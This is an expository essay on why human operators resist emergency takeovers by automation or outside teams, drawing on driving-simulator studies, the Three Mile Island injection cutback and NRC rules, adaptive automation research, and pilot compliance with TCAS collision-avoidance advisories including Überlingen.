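# Why operators resist when an automated system or outside team takes control in an emergency

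## What a takeover is and how operators resist it

In an emergency in a cockpit, control room or hospital ward, control often passes from the operator to an automated system or an outside team. Organisations arrange this because the operator may be too slow or may have misread the situation. Some operators resist, sometimes rightly, by delaying the handover, continuing to act after it, or undoing what the system or team does.

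*Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention* (Fricke, Schieben and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which forty people in a driving simulator faced a collision they could not avoid. The car then steered itself to make the crash less severe. Most of the drivers gripped the wheel hard or steered the other way, and about half braked. When the researchers questioned them afterwards, very few knew that the car had steered.

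The operator is the person running the system when the emergency begins, such as a driver, a pilot, or a nurse with a deteriorating patient. In a takeover, control or the right to decide passes from the operator to an automated system or an outside team. An outside team is a group of people who step in for the emergency but do not normally run the system or treat the patient. Resistance is anything the operator does or fails to do that blocks, undoes, delays or works against a takeover. It counts whatever the motive, so it includes a startled driver's grip on the wheel, and it does not imply fault, since some takeovers are mistakes. An override is a narrower term for an action by the operator that cancels or reverses what an automated system is doing.

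A takeover moves authority, the recognised right to decide what happens, away from the operator, but may well leave the operator with responsibility, which means being answerable for the result. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, cite the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". Read strictly, this rules out a car that brakes without the driver's command. They argue that safety sometimes requires a machine to take authority without the operator's permission. They also doubt that it is wise to blame a person who held all the authority but had almost no time to use it.

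Much of the research on control changing hands is about the handback, in which automation returns control to a person. Bainbridge (1983) described process plants that run automatically in normal conditions and rely on a human operator to step in when conditions become abnormal. The literature is now very large. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites one review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers resume control from an automated car, and another of 189 studies on the design of the warnings that prompt them. That literature uses "take-over" to mean the driver taking control back from the car. The person in a handback has been supervising, perhaps badly, and may have lost track of the situation or lost practice, whereas the operator in a takeover is usually already at the controls and carrying out a plan. Automation bias, the tendency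 to accept an automated system's output or actions even when other evidence contradicts them, is the opposite of resisting a takeover and belongs with the problem of human oversight.

### Three grades of takeover

How an operator can resist a takeover depends on how much control it leaves them. In the mildest form, the system gives an order and the operator carries it out. In the next, the system acts, but the operator can override it. In the strongest, the system acts and the operator cannot override it.

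Inagaki and Sheridan describe a case that shows all of these. A driver is about to change lanes and has not noticed a faster car coming up from behind. The computer can sound a warning, which leaves the steering to the driver, as an order would, though the driver is not obliged to obey a warning. It can use what they call soft protection, stiffening the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder to change lanes. Or it can use hard protection, ignoring the driver's steering for a while. Aircraft makers have also chosen differently between soft and hard protection. Young et al., in *Driving automation*, describe the Airbus A320 and A340 as hard-protection aircraft, whose automation can override the pilot, and the Boeing 777 as a soft-protection aircraft, whose automation cannot.

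Engineers often use a finer scale. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a study of automation by a US scientific advisory body, sets out ten levels. At the lowest, the computer offers no help. At successively higher levels, it suggests a single action, carries it out if the human approves, or allows a limited time for a veto before acting. At the highest, it decides everything and ignores the human. The scale is useful for design, but it grades who decides and who gets told, with no separate level for actions the operator can cancel after they have begun. That option matters a great deal in an emergency.

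The three grades also apply to outside teams. A specialist can tell the ward doctor what to do, start treatment that the ward doctor can still cancel, or take full charge of the patient.

### Forms of resistance

If a takeover starts only when the operator calls for it, the operator can resist by not calling. This resistance is easy to miss and hard to count because nothing visible happens. If the system gives orders, the operator can resist by doing nothing or by doing something other than what was ordered.

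An operator can counteract a system that is already acting for itself. The standard example is the crash of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, recount how the pilots accidentally engaged the autopilot's go-around mode, which abandons a landing and climbs away. They wanted to land, so they pushed the control column forward. On other aircraft that push would have disconnected the autopilot, but on this one, in go-around mode, the crew had to deselect it by hand. The pilots kept forcing the nose down with the elevators while the autopilot kept raising it with the trim, until the aircraft was so far out of balance that nobody could fly it. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), by a team at the FAA, the US aviation regulator,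 gives the death toll as 264 and lists the conflicting actions of crew and autopilot among the contributing factors. Nagoya is an unusual takeover because the crew triggered it themselves and there was no emergency until the struggle created one. It still shows why counteracting a system can be worse than either letting it finish or stopping it outright, since the aircraft completed neither the landing nor the climb.

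The last form of resistance is switching the automation off. This at least leaves a single party in control, but that party may not be able to handle the emergency. Sheridan and Nadler, summarizing observations by the human-factors researcher Asaf Degani, note that disengaging automation in an emergency has sometimes led to disaster because the manual recovery was wrong or too slow, and that leaving it engaged has sometimes done the same because the automation could not cope.

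### Five candidate causes

The same act can have different causes. A pilot who does not follow an order may resent it, may not have heard it, or may think there is no time to comply. The table lists five possible causes and the evidence that would help identify each one.

| Candidate cause | What lies behind the resistance | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost authority | The operator objects to someone or something else deciding | Resistance persists when the operator has good information, enough time and nothing to fear from an inquiry |
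| Perceived delay | The operator believes that handing over, or waiting for the system or team to act, will cost time the emergency does not allow | Resistance falls when the handover gets quicker or the emergency leaves more time |
| Missing or wrong information | The operator does not know that a takeover is happening, does not know its purpose, or has a false picture of the emergency | The action makes sense given what the instruments showed, and stops when the picture improves |
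| Fear of blame | The operator expects trouble for calling, for letting go, or for the result | Resistance changes with the rules on discipline and liability while time and information stay the same |
| Bodily reflex | The body reacts before the operator has decided anything | The reaction comes almost at once, even in people who favour the system or do not know it has acted |

Accidents seldom allow such clean comparisons, because several causes can act together and investigators cannot rerun the event with one of them removed. Operators' later accounts are useful but not decisive, because someone who feared blame has good reason to tell an inquiry that there was no time.

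Simulator studies are better at showing why operators resist, though only to a point. Almost none of the drivers studied by Fricke and colleagues noticed the system act, so they are very unlikely to have been defending their authority against it. Reflex and missing information are the obvious explanations. When the researchers told the drivers to hold the wheel loosely on a second drive, significantly fewer gripped it hard, so the reaction can be influenced. But the drivers had already been through the situation once, so the instruction may not explain all of the change.

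Inagaki and Sheridan report simulator experiments that look more like evidence that people resist because they lose authority. The simulated computer made no errors. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not fully accept hard protection that stopped them from changing lanes, even though it prevented accidents better than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a takeover that does what they have failed to do, but are reluctant when it forbids what they want to do. That seems plausible, but drivers might also object because they lack information. A driver who has not seen the car behind has good reason to think the computer is wrong. Researchers could test this by showing drivers the approaching car before the system blocks the steering and checking whether they still object.

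Fear of blame is also awkward because it can lead to either resistance or compliance. Operators may cling to control if they will have to answer for the outcome, but they may follow an order against their own judgement if they will have to answer for disobeying it.

Perceived delay comes in three kinds, which call for different remedies. Often the handover itself takes time, because the operator has to call the team, wait for it and explain the case while the emergency continues. A faster call or a shorter briefing would help. In other cases the system seems to act too late. Designers have a reason to make it wait, since, as Inagaki and Sheridan point out, a computer that gathers information until the last possible moment makes fewer false interventions. But an alert driver who spots the danger early sees only that the car is not braking. Setting the system to act sooner would fix this but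 cause more nuisance activations, which are takeovers or alarms that come when the operator had the situation under control. Finally, some takeovers end before the operator can work out what is happening. This kind of delay overlaps with missing information, because a clear signal might help as much as extra time.

One question in all the cases is whether it matters who gains the authority an operator loses. The National Research Council touched on this when discussing "free flight", a plan to let pilots choose their own routes and take more responsibility for keeping clear of other aircraft. It wrote that an air traffic controller's perceived loss of authority to pilots or to automation "may have equivalent human factors implications" for the design of the controller's workstation. The remark is tentative, does not concern emergencies, and is not accompanied by an experiment. But if the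 equivalence holds more widely, a doctor's reaction to an emergency team and a pilot's reaction to an autopilot should be similar once time, information and blame are taken into account.

There is some reason to expect that takeovers by people and by automated systems are at least partly alike. Sheridan and Nadler describe an iron and steel plant where accidents clustered at the boundary between the blast-furnace and transport departments. People were unsure who was in control in boundary areas and wherever two or more controllers ran the same process, whether the controllers were human or automated. But an operator can be unsure who has authority without minding its loss.

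### When an override is worth having

An override lets the operator stop a takeover that is wrong. It also lets the operator stop one that is right. Inagaki and Sheridan's formulas for the lane-change case make the cost plain. With hard protection, the chance of preventing a collision is

P(the computer detects the lane change) × P(it recognises that the lane is unsafe).

Soft protection prevents one of these collisions only if the driver also yields when the wheel stiffens, so it can never prevent more of them than hard protection. It is better when the computer misjudges a clear lane as unsafe. Both kinds then intervene equally often, but soft protection lets the driver steer through the resistance.

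Weighing the one against the other is a matter of expected value. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, use this approach to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their method combines each one's rates of misses and false alarms with the prior probability of a failure and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. The same reasoning gives a simple rule for overrides. Let

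- q be the share of takeovers that are wrong, in the sense that letting them run does more harm than cancelling them;
- d be the chance that the operator overrides a wrong takeover;
- h be the chance that the operator overrides a right one.

Over many takeovers, the override rescues a share q × d and spoils a share (1 − q) × h. If the losses are equal either way, the override helps when

q × d > (1 − q) × h.

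As an invented example, suppose that 2% of takeovers are wrong, and that the operator overrides 80% of those but also 10% of the right ones. The left side is 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016 and the right side is 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098, so overriding does harm. In 10,000 takeovers, the operator would rescue 160 and spoil 980. If the operator overrides only 1% of the right takeovers, the right side drops to 0.0098 and overriding helps, with 160 rescued and 98 spoiled. At this error rate, right takeovers outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so overriding helps only if the operator is more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong takeover as a right one, however many wrong takeovers the operator catches.

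An override that causes more errors than it prevents can still be worth having if the errors it prevents are harmful enough. In the harmful example, this would be true if letting a wrong takeover run did more than about six times as much harm as cancelling a right one (0.098 ÷ 0.016).

The share of takeovers that are wrong also depends on how rare real emergencies are. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a system catches 99% of the dangerous situations and misfires in one of every 10,000 safe ones. Even at that accuracy, about half of its takeovers will be wrong. The override then helps if the operator is even slightly more likely to cancel a wrong takeover than a right one.

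Designers can also change d and h, but seldom one without the other. *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* reports that, in studies from the European project interactIVe, drivers tended to hold the steering wheel and so disturb automatic steering. Temporarily disconnecting the steering wheel from the road wheels would solve this, but the driver would then be unable to correct a false activation, such as a swerve into oncoming traffic. The researchers therefore tested a vehicle with 45 participants that temporarily disconnected the driver but treated counter-steering above a set threshold as an override. A high threshold lowers h by filtering out reflexes, but also lowers d by making deliberate corrections harder.

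Nobody knows these quantities well outside the laboratory. Once an operator overrides a takeover, nobody can usually observe how it would have ended, so an inquiry has to reconstruct events to judge whether the machine's action was correct.

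## Operators who cut back the automatic cooling at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let water out. An emergency cooling system started automatically, but the operators cut its flow by more than 90 percent. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the system alone, even with the valve stuck open.

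In a pressurised water reactor, pumps drive water through the hot core and on to the steam generators. There the water heats a separate supply, the feedwater, which boils into steam that drives the turbine. High pressure keeps the reactor's own water liquid. The pressuriser, a tank of water with steam above it, regulates that pressure. After the control rods stop the nuclear reaction, radioactive decay still produces heat, at first at about 6% of the earlier rate, so the fuel still needs water around it. If the pressure drops sharply, as it would after a leak, pumps automatically force in more water. At Three Mile Island this system, called high pressure injection, delivered about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute.

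### The first ten minutes

Just after 4 a.m. the feedwater pumps stopped. The reactor's water heated and expanded, and within seconds a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opened to let off pressure. Eight seconds into the accident the reactor shut itself down. At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open, and water began to drain through it. The light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

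The operators also turned on a pump by hand to add water, because water shrinks as it cools. Emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, but two closed valves blocked their flow, and the steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes.

About two minutes into the accident, the pressure had dropped to 1,600 pounds per square inch (psi), from a peak of more than 2,300, and high pressure injection began. The water level in the pressuriser kept rising. About two and a half minutes later, Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, shut down one injection pump and reduced the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. According to *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent to reactor owners eight days after the accident, the second pump stopped at about ten and a half minutes, and injection restarted about a minute later.

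By then the water in the reactor was boiling. Steam pushed liquid water out of the reactor and up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the reactor emptied. The system seemed too full to the operators, so they began draining water from it through another pipe.

In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of all the coolant, escaped through the stuck valve and this drain. The rate varied, but the loss averaged 320 gallons a minute. Full injection would have supplied about three times that amount, while the reduced flow supplied less than a third of the average loss.

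Soon after 5 a.m. the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water. The operators feared this would damage them and had switched all four off by 5:41. At 6:22 they closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water. The operators did not turn the injection pumps back up until about 7:20, and then for only 18 minutes. The President's Commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on around 90% of the fuel rods, though the plant retained almost all of the radioactive iodine that escaped from the fuel.

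### Why they cut the flow

Frederick later testified that the rapidly rising water level made him think too much water was being injected and that "we were soon going to have a solid system". A solid system is completely full of water, with no steam cushion in the pressuriser, which makes pressure harder to control and may damage equipment. The operators' training had conditioned them to prevent this by keeping the pressuriser level within limits.

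The operators misunderstood what was happening even though they had a correct pressure reading. The pressure was falling while the temperature held steady, and from this they should have concluded that the reactor was losing coolant. But they had been trained to give priority to the level gauge, which read high. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at 4:45 and was also puzzled, because he had never seen a high level and a low pressure together.

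Other clues were easy to explain away. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200 °F in the pipe below the relief valve as a sign that the valve was open, and the temperature reached 285 °F. But the pipe had run hot for some time because of a small leak, and the shift supervisor thought the high reading came from heat left over from the valve's brief opening. Meanwhile, more than 100 alarms went off, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones.

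Loss of authority explains very little of why the operators cut back the cooling. Eight minutes into the accident, the other control room operator, Craig Faust, found the closed valves that were blocking the emergency feedwater and opened them. The crew was helping one automatic system to work within minutes of cutting back another. They also drained water through the second pipe, which served the same mistaken aim but did not override an automatic system. If they had started the injection pumps themselves, they would very probably have turned them down in response to the same readings.

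The crew was also open to outside help. Shortly after 6 a.m. Leland Rogers, the site representative of the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, asked by telephone whether the backup valve was closed, and Kunder sent someone to check. It is unclear whether this question led the crew to close the valve. Frederick once credited a supervisor from the next shift, and another time said that he and his colleagues closed it because they could think of nothing else to try.

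In September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, also interfered with the injection when a relief valve stuck open and the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell. There were no serious consequences because they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was at only 9% power. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core. An official at the regulator and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, had each raised related concerns more than a year before the Three Mile Island accident. The President's Commission found that nobody passed a warning on to the operators.

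The Three Mile Island operators said they cut back the automatic cooling because they believed the system was about to overfill. Other evidence supports their account: the recorded level did go off the top of the scale, and a different crew had reacted similarly to similar readings. The operators felt pressed for time, but only because of this belief. They may also have feared trouble for breaking a trained rule, though nothing in the record indicates this. They took two and a half minutes to act, which is too long for a bodily reflex.

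Strong injection did not return until almost an hour after the backup valve was closed. This delay fits less neatly with wrong information as the cause, because the operators should have restored the injection once they understood what was happening. Most likely, they still did not understand. Even after senior staff took charge, they were slow to recognise that the core was damaged.

*Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) treats the accident as a failure of interface design and argues that the automation followed a philosophy that "sidelined human control". The paper is right about the interface, but its second claim does not fit the injection system, which the operators could control as they liked, with bad results. The paper proposes physical switches that move to show what a system is doing and resist unsafe actions, in some versions giving way if the operator pushes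 harder. A switch that followed the actual position of the relief valve would have solved the problem of the misleading light. A stiff injection control would probably have helped less, because a crew convinced that the system was about to overfill had good reason to push harder. The switches exist only as a concept with early prototypes, so their effect in an emergency is unknown.

### Written conditions for stopping the injection

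The regulator's first response was close to a ban. In *Bulletin 79-05A* the NRC told the owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors to make sure that operators did not override the automatic actions of safety systems. If low pressure had started the injection, it had to keep running until one of two conditions held:

- both pumps of a separate low-pressure system were each delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute, and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes; or
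- high pressure injection had run for 20 minutes, and the water in the pipes into and out of the reactor was at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point at the current pressure.

If operators stopped the injection under the second condition and the 50-degree margin then disappeared, they had to start it again.

The margin below boiling is a much better guide than the pressuriser level because it combines temperature and pressure to show how close the water is to turning to steam. Neither condition would have let the Three Mile Island crew cut the flow when they did. The pumps had run for two and a half minutes, and by the sixth minute the margin was zero. The bulletin also required plants to instruct operators not to rely on the pressuriser level alone. In a memorandum attached to the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979), the regulator's advisory committee on reactor safety went further and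 recommended that operators always have a display warning them when the water was nearing its boiling point, which would address the cause of the override as well as the override itself.

The near-ban lasted 16 days, until the NRC issued *Bulletin 79-05B*. It kept the conditions but allowed operators to override a safety system if its continued operation would make the plant unsafe, for example if injection threatened the reactor vessel, the steel container around the core. The NRC had at first used softer wording for reactors from other manufacturers, telling operators not to override safety systems "without careful review of plant conditions". A crew that believed it had already done this review, as the Three Mile Island crew did, could have complied and still cut the flow. *Bulletin 79-06A* replaced that wording with nearly the same conditions as *Bulletin 79-05B* and the same exception.

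The exception allows for the main objection to such rules, that forbidding early intervention does harm when the automatic response is wrong. The best-known example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automation pushed the nose down when it should not have. A smaller one occurred at Three Mile Island, where a pump started automatically and began moving radioactive water out of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. Frederick did not know where the water was coming from and recommended stopping the building's two sump pumps. The crew stopped them at about 4:39, and this override was correct, although Frederick had wrongly cut the injection half an hour earlier.

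A rule can restrict overrides without banning them. The sump pumps were ordinary drainage equipment, so the rule on safety systems would not have stopped Frederick from acting. For the injection, the rule states what the operator must observe before stopping it. This requirement should reduce the share of correct takeovers that operators cancel by more than it reduces the share of wrong takeovers they cancel. Wrongly stopping the injection is also more dangerous than wrongly continuing it, since an overfilled system may damage equipment but an uncovered core overheats.

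This is a good reply for injection, where engineers know the main dangers in advance and can put numbers on them, but it is weaker for the general exception. The Three Mile Island operators thought continued injection was unsafe, so a rule that said only "unless unsafe" would have let them cut it back. The temperature and pressure conditions would have stopped them, but those depend on working instruments, and several instruments went off scale during the accident.

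Another approach is to design a plant so that nobody needs to act for a set period after something goes wrong, which gives the operators time to work out what has happened. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the NRC, describes a design by the American company NuScale in which up to 12 small reactors sit in a shared pool that can cool them for more than 30 days after a loss of mains power, without powered pumps. But a no-action period protects mainly against operators who are too slow. At Three Mile Island, nobody needed to touch the injection pumps either, and the operators caused harm by acting too soon. Preventing that takes a further restriction that forbids a particular action for a set time, such as the 20-minute minimum.

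### Automation that responds to the operator

High pressure injection starts in response to the state of the plant. Adaptive automation can also respond to the state of the operator, taking over tasks when it detects overload or poor performance and giving them back later. According to O'Hara and Higgins, the operator can command these changes, or the system can make them after an event in the plant, a drop in the operator's measured performance, or signs of strain in the operator's brain or heart activity.

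Each has a drawback. Giving a command takes effort just when the operator is busiest. A performance trigger does nothing until performance has already fallen. Bodily signals change quickly, so a system that follows them too closely may keep switching tasks back and forth.

O'Hara and Higgins found that operators generally preferred to command the changes themselves. The most informative experiment they review is by Li et al. (2013), in which students moved a simulated robot arm. Participants preferred commanding changes to having the system make them automatically when performance dropped, because they felt more in control and because unexpected changes sometimes confused them. The preference alone therefore does not show whether authority or information mattered more. However, participants liked a combination of the two methods better than either one alone, and the combination generally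 gave better performance and a lower workload. They could override any change the system made. This suggests that people will accept automatic changes if they can also command changes themselves and override the system's.

Kidwell et al. (2012) found that students supervising several simulated vehicles performed better and felt more confident when they commanded the changes themselves, but their workload went up. In an emergency, that extra work could keep an operator from calling for help at all.

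At Three Mile Island, such a system could have opened the feedwater valves that the crew overlooked for eight minutes, or it could have stopped Frederick from cutting the injection. If Inagaki and Sheridan's conjecture about acceptance is right, the crew would have welcomed the first intervention and objected to the second. Only the second would have saved the core, because the delay in opening the valves had no significant effect on the outcome.

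This extrapolates from limited evidence. Most of the experiments that O'Hara and Higgins review used students in simulations, many of them supervising unmanned vehicles, and there was very little research in nuclear plants. One experiment simulated a reactor shutdown, but its participants were graduate students, and the level of automation changed on a fixed schedule regardless of their state. Licensed operators in a real emergency may react differently.

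Nuclear designers have so far been cautious about taking control from operators. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, operators choose between manual, semi-automatic and automatic control for normal operations. The control system cannot change safety systems by itself, and it returns to manual if the reactor shuts down suddenly or something abnormal happens. NuScale planned to use adaptive automation for the alarms and displays. When a reactor trips, its alarms fall silent automatically so that the crew can concentrate on the important ones, and during a disturbance the large overview screen switches to the relevant information. Faust, who had faced more than 100 alarms in 1979, said afterwards that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

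## Pilots who do not follow collision-avoidance orders

The emergency cooling at Three Mile Island started by itself, and the operators turned it down. On most airliners, the system that prevents mid-air collisions only gives orders, which the pilot must carry out within seconds, even if an air traffic controller asks for the opposite. Pilots often respond late or weakly, and sometimes not at all.

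### How the system takes control

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of ground controllers. About once a second, it sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with information such as the aircraft's height. TCAS uses the replies to work out how far away each aircraft is and how fast the gap is closing. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the approximate time until the two aircraft are closest. For example, two aircraft 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds.

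When another aircraft is too close in height and will soon reach its closest approach, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, usually 20 to 48 seconds before that point, to help the crew find the other aircraft and get ready. If the danger continues, a resolution advisory follows, usually with 15 to 35 seconds left. It is a spoken command such as "Climb, climb" or "Level off, level off", and the instruments show which vertical speeds to avoid. The commands never include turns. If both aircraft carry TCAS and both need to move, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

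International rules leave pilots little discretion. Pilots must respond to a first resolution advisory within five seconds and to any later change within two and a half seconds, according to *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. They must never manoeuvre against an advisory. The rules make an exception when following an advisory would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over it.

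An advisory also takes authority away from the controller. Once a crew leaves its assigned path to follow an advisory, or reports one, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others that the manoeuvre affects. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Controllers may not know they have lost this authority, because they often learn of an advisory only when the crew tells them.

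### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was working two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

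The Boeing crew obeyed their collision-avoidance system. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the system was calling for a climb, but the controller repeated his instruction to descend and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided near the town of Überlingen about 36 seconds after the advisories began. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, many of them children on a holiday trip.

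The Tupolev crew received conflicting orders from TCAS and the controller, and followed the controller's. The controller did not know that TCAS had issued an order. German investigators found that the rules were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operations manual described TCAS as an addition to the controller's instructions. Wrong information and uncertainty about who was in charge explain the crew's decision better than reluctance to give up control. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international aviation rules, later revised the wording to make clear that a TCAS advisory takes priority over a controller's instructions.

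Crews do not always follow TCAS, even when the rule is clear. On 10 June 2011, after an error by air traffic control, an Airbus A319 and a small Raytheon 390 business jet were on conflicting paths over Switzerland. The business jet was already climbing when TCAS ordered it to climb, and its crew complied. Nine seconds later the controller told them to descend and they did, although TCAS was still displaying the order to climb. The Airbus was also descending, as its own advisory required. The controller then realised that TCAS must be active and told the business jet's crew to follow it, but six seconds later the aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles (1.1 km) apart horizontally.

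The jet's crew had twice read back the controller's instructions without mentioning the advisory, so he could not tell from their replies that he had lost authority. *TCAS RA Survey*, a page on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, adds that both pilots were managers at their airline and that the airline's procedures required them to keep following TCAS. The investigators could not explain why they had not. The pilots may have given more weight to a live voice, from someone who seemed to understand the whole situation, than to a recorded command.

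### What radar recordings show

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) measured how common resistance is, which accidents and near misses cannot show. It used 12 months of radar recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. The recordings cover more than nine million flight hours and contain 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, which the researchers considered long enough for a pilot to respond.

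Of the 1,176 collision-avoidance orders, 144 told pilots only to avoid certain vertical speeds. Compliance with these could not be assessed because the radar messages do not give the limits. Pilots were correctly following 38% of the other 1,032 orders after 8 seconds. In 34% of cases, the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction to the one ordered.

These figures come from the researchers' first method, Method A, which compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the required one at a fixed moment. At 8 seconds this is too strict. The standard assumption is that a pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then changes the vertical speed with an acceleration of 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. A typical order to climb or descend requires 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. From level flight, reaching that speed takes

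25 ÷ (0.25 × 32.2) = 3.1 seconds.

Adding the 5 seconds of reaction time gives 8.1 seconds, so a pilot who responds exactly as the standard assumes is slightly too late. If the aircraft was descending at 1,500 feet per minute when the order to climb came, the change in vertical speed is twice as large and the total is 11.2 seconds.

The same arithmetic explains much of the 34%. Nine in ten of those cases involved orders to level off, which typically come when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned height and another aircraft is at the next level. Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft ordered to stop climbing were climbing at an average of more than 2,100 feet per minute when the order came. At that speed, a pilot who responds as the standard assumes will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after 8 seconds. Method A can count this as flying the opposite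 way, even though the pilot is already levelling off.

The second method, Method B, allows for the reaction time and the limit on acceleration. It credits a pilot whose vertical speed is changing fast enough in the right direction, and counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction.

| Response to the first advisory | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
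|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No measurable response | not separated | not separated | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Stronger than required | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

Michalski and Drozdowski think Method A may count too many opposite responses, but say they would need data recorded on board to settle the question. Even by the lenient method, pilots properly followed only a little over half of the advisories.

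The improvement between 8 and 12 seconds under Method A comes almost entirely from orders to level off. The share of these that pilots followed rose from 43% to 63%, while the share for orders to climb or descend rose only from 24% to 26%. Slow reactions and the limits of the aircraft cannot explain the low figures for climb and descend orders, because by 12 seconds a standard response has had time to change the vertical speed by almost 3,400 feet per minute, more than most of these orders required. Under Method B, there was no measurable response to nearly a quarter of the climb and descend orders that were still active.

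The 12-second figures leave out advisories that had already ended, but they do not appear to understate compliance by excluding crews who promptly followed the orders and solved the problem. At the 8-second mark, crews were following 24% of the climb and descend orders that ended before 12 seconds, compared with 35% of those that continued.

Crews in level flight were the least likely to react. When TCAS ordered them to climb or descend, 24 of 38 showed no measurable response after 8 seconds, compared with 39 of 232 crews that were already climbing or descending. Perhaps a crew already at its assigned altitude sees less reason to leave it. The numbers are small, though, and radar cannot show what a crew saw or thought.

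Not responding seems to reduce safety. Michalski and Drozdowski compared the vertical distance between aircraft in the closest encounters. By Method B, crews that did not respond to a climb order passed an average of 297 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with 625 feet for crews that followed it. For descend orders, the averages were 250 and 393 feet. But only two crews in this comparison followed a climb order and five followed a descend order, and there was no clear pattern for orders to level off.

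Compliance may also depend on who employs the pilots. Measured by Method B, airline crews followed 59% of advisories and business aircraft crews followed 40%. The difference could come from training, supervision or the kind of flying, but the radar data are not enough to tell which.

Pilots can also resist in advance by setting TCAS to give traffic advisories only. Some do this briefly when landing on parallel runways, to avoid unwanted orders about an aircraft they are watching. Michalski and Drozdowski found this setting on 0.6% of airline flights in a two-week sample, leaving out short periods and low altitudes. They think most of these crews had chosen it by mistake, so the figure is weak evidence of resistance.

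### What pilots say about it

The radar study did not examine why pilots failed to comply. SKYbrary's summary, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, last modified in March 2025, still describes the reasons as a matter for separate research. The best available evidence on their reasons is EUROCONTROL's earlier survey, a voluntary online questionnaire that 3,800 pilots answered.

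About 36% of the pilots surveyed had received at least one resolution advisory in the previous five years. Those who gave a number reported at least 2,048 advisories between them, and EUROCONTROL estimated that crews had not followed 229, or about 11%. The figure is approximate because the questionnaire's highest answer was "3 or more" and more than a quarter of the pilots who admitted not following an advisory did not say how often.

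The radar study's 62% and the survey's 11% differ mostly because they use different standards for following an advisory. The survey asked pilots whether they had been unable to follow an advisory or had not followed it precisely. A pilot who climbed promptly but too gently may well remember complying, while the radar study counts that as a failure. Of the pilots who described what they did instead, 46% had not manoeuvred at all and 6% had gone the opposite way. Applying these shares to the 11% suggests that crews did nothing or the opposite in about 6% of all advisories. This is fairly close to the corresponding figures under Method B, which are 10% at 8 seconds and 7% at 12 seconds.

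Forgetting and embarrassment probably explain some of the remaining difference between the two studies. The survey asked pilots to recall up to five years of flying and to report conduct that often broke the rules, and EUROCONTROL warned that this could lead to under-reporting. The studies also cover different parts of a flight. About 3% of the advisories assessed by radar occurred below roughly 3,000 feet, compared with 46% of the advisories that surveyed pilots said they had not followed.

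The survey received 131 answers about why pilots had not followed an advisory. The most common reason, given in 59 (45%), was that the pilots had the other aircraft in sight or were avoiding it visually. In 20 cases (15%) the advisory ended before they could respond, and in 14 (11%) they were too close to the ground. In only five (4%) had they followed a contrary instruction from a controller, so the mistake at Überlingen now seems to be a rare form of resistance.

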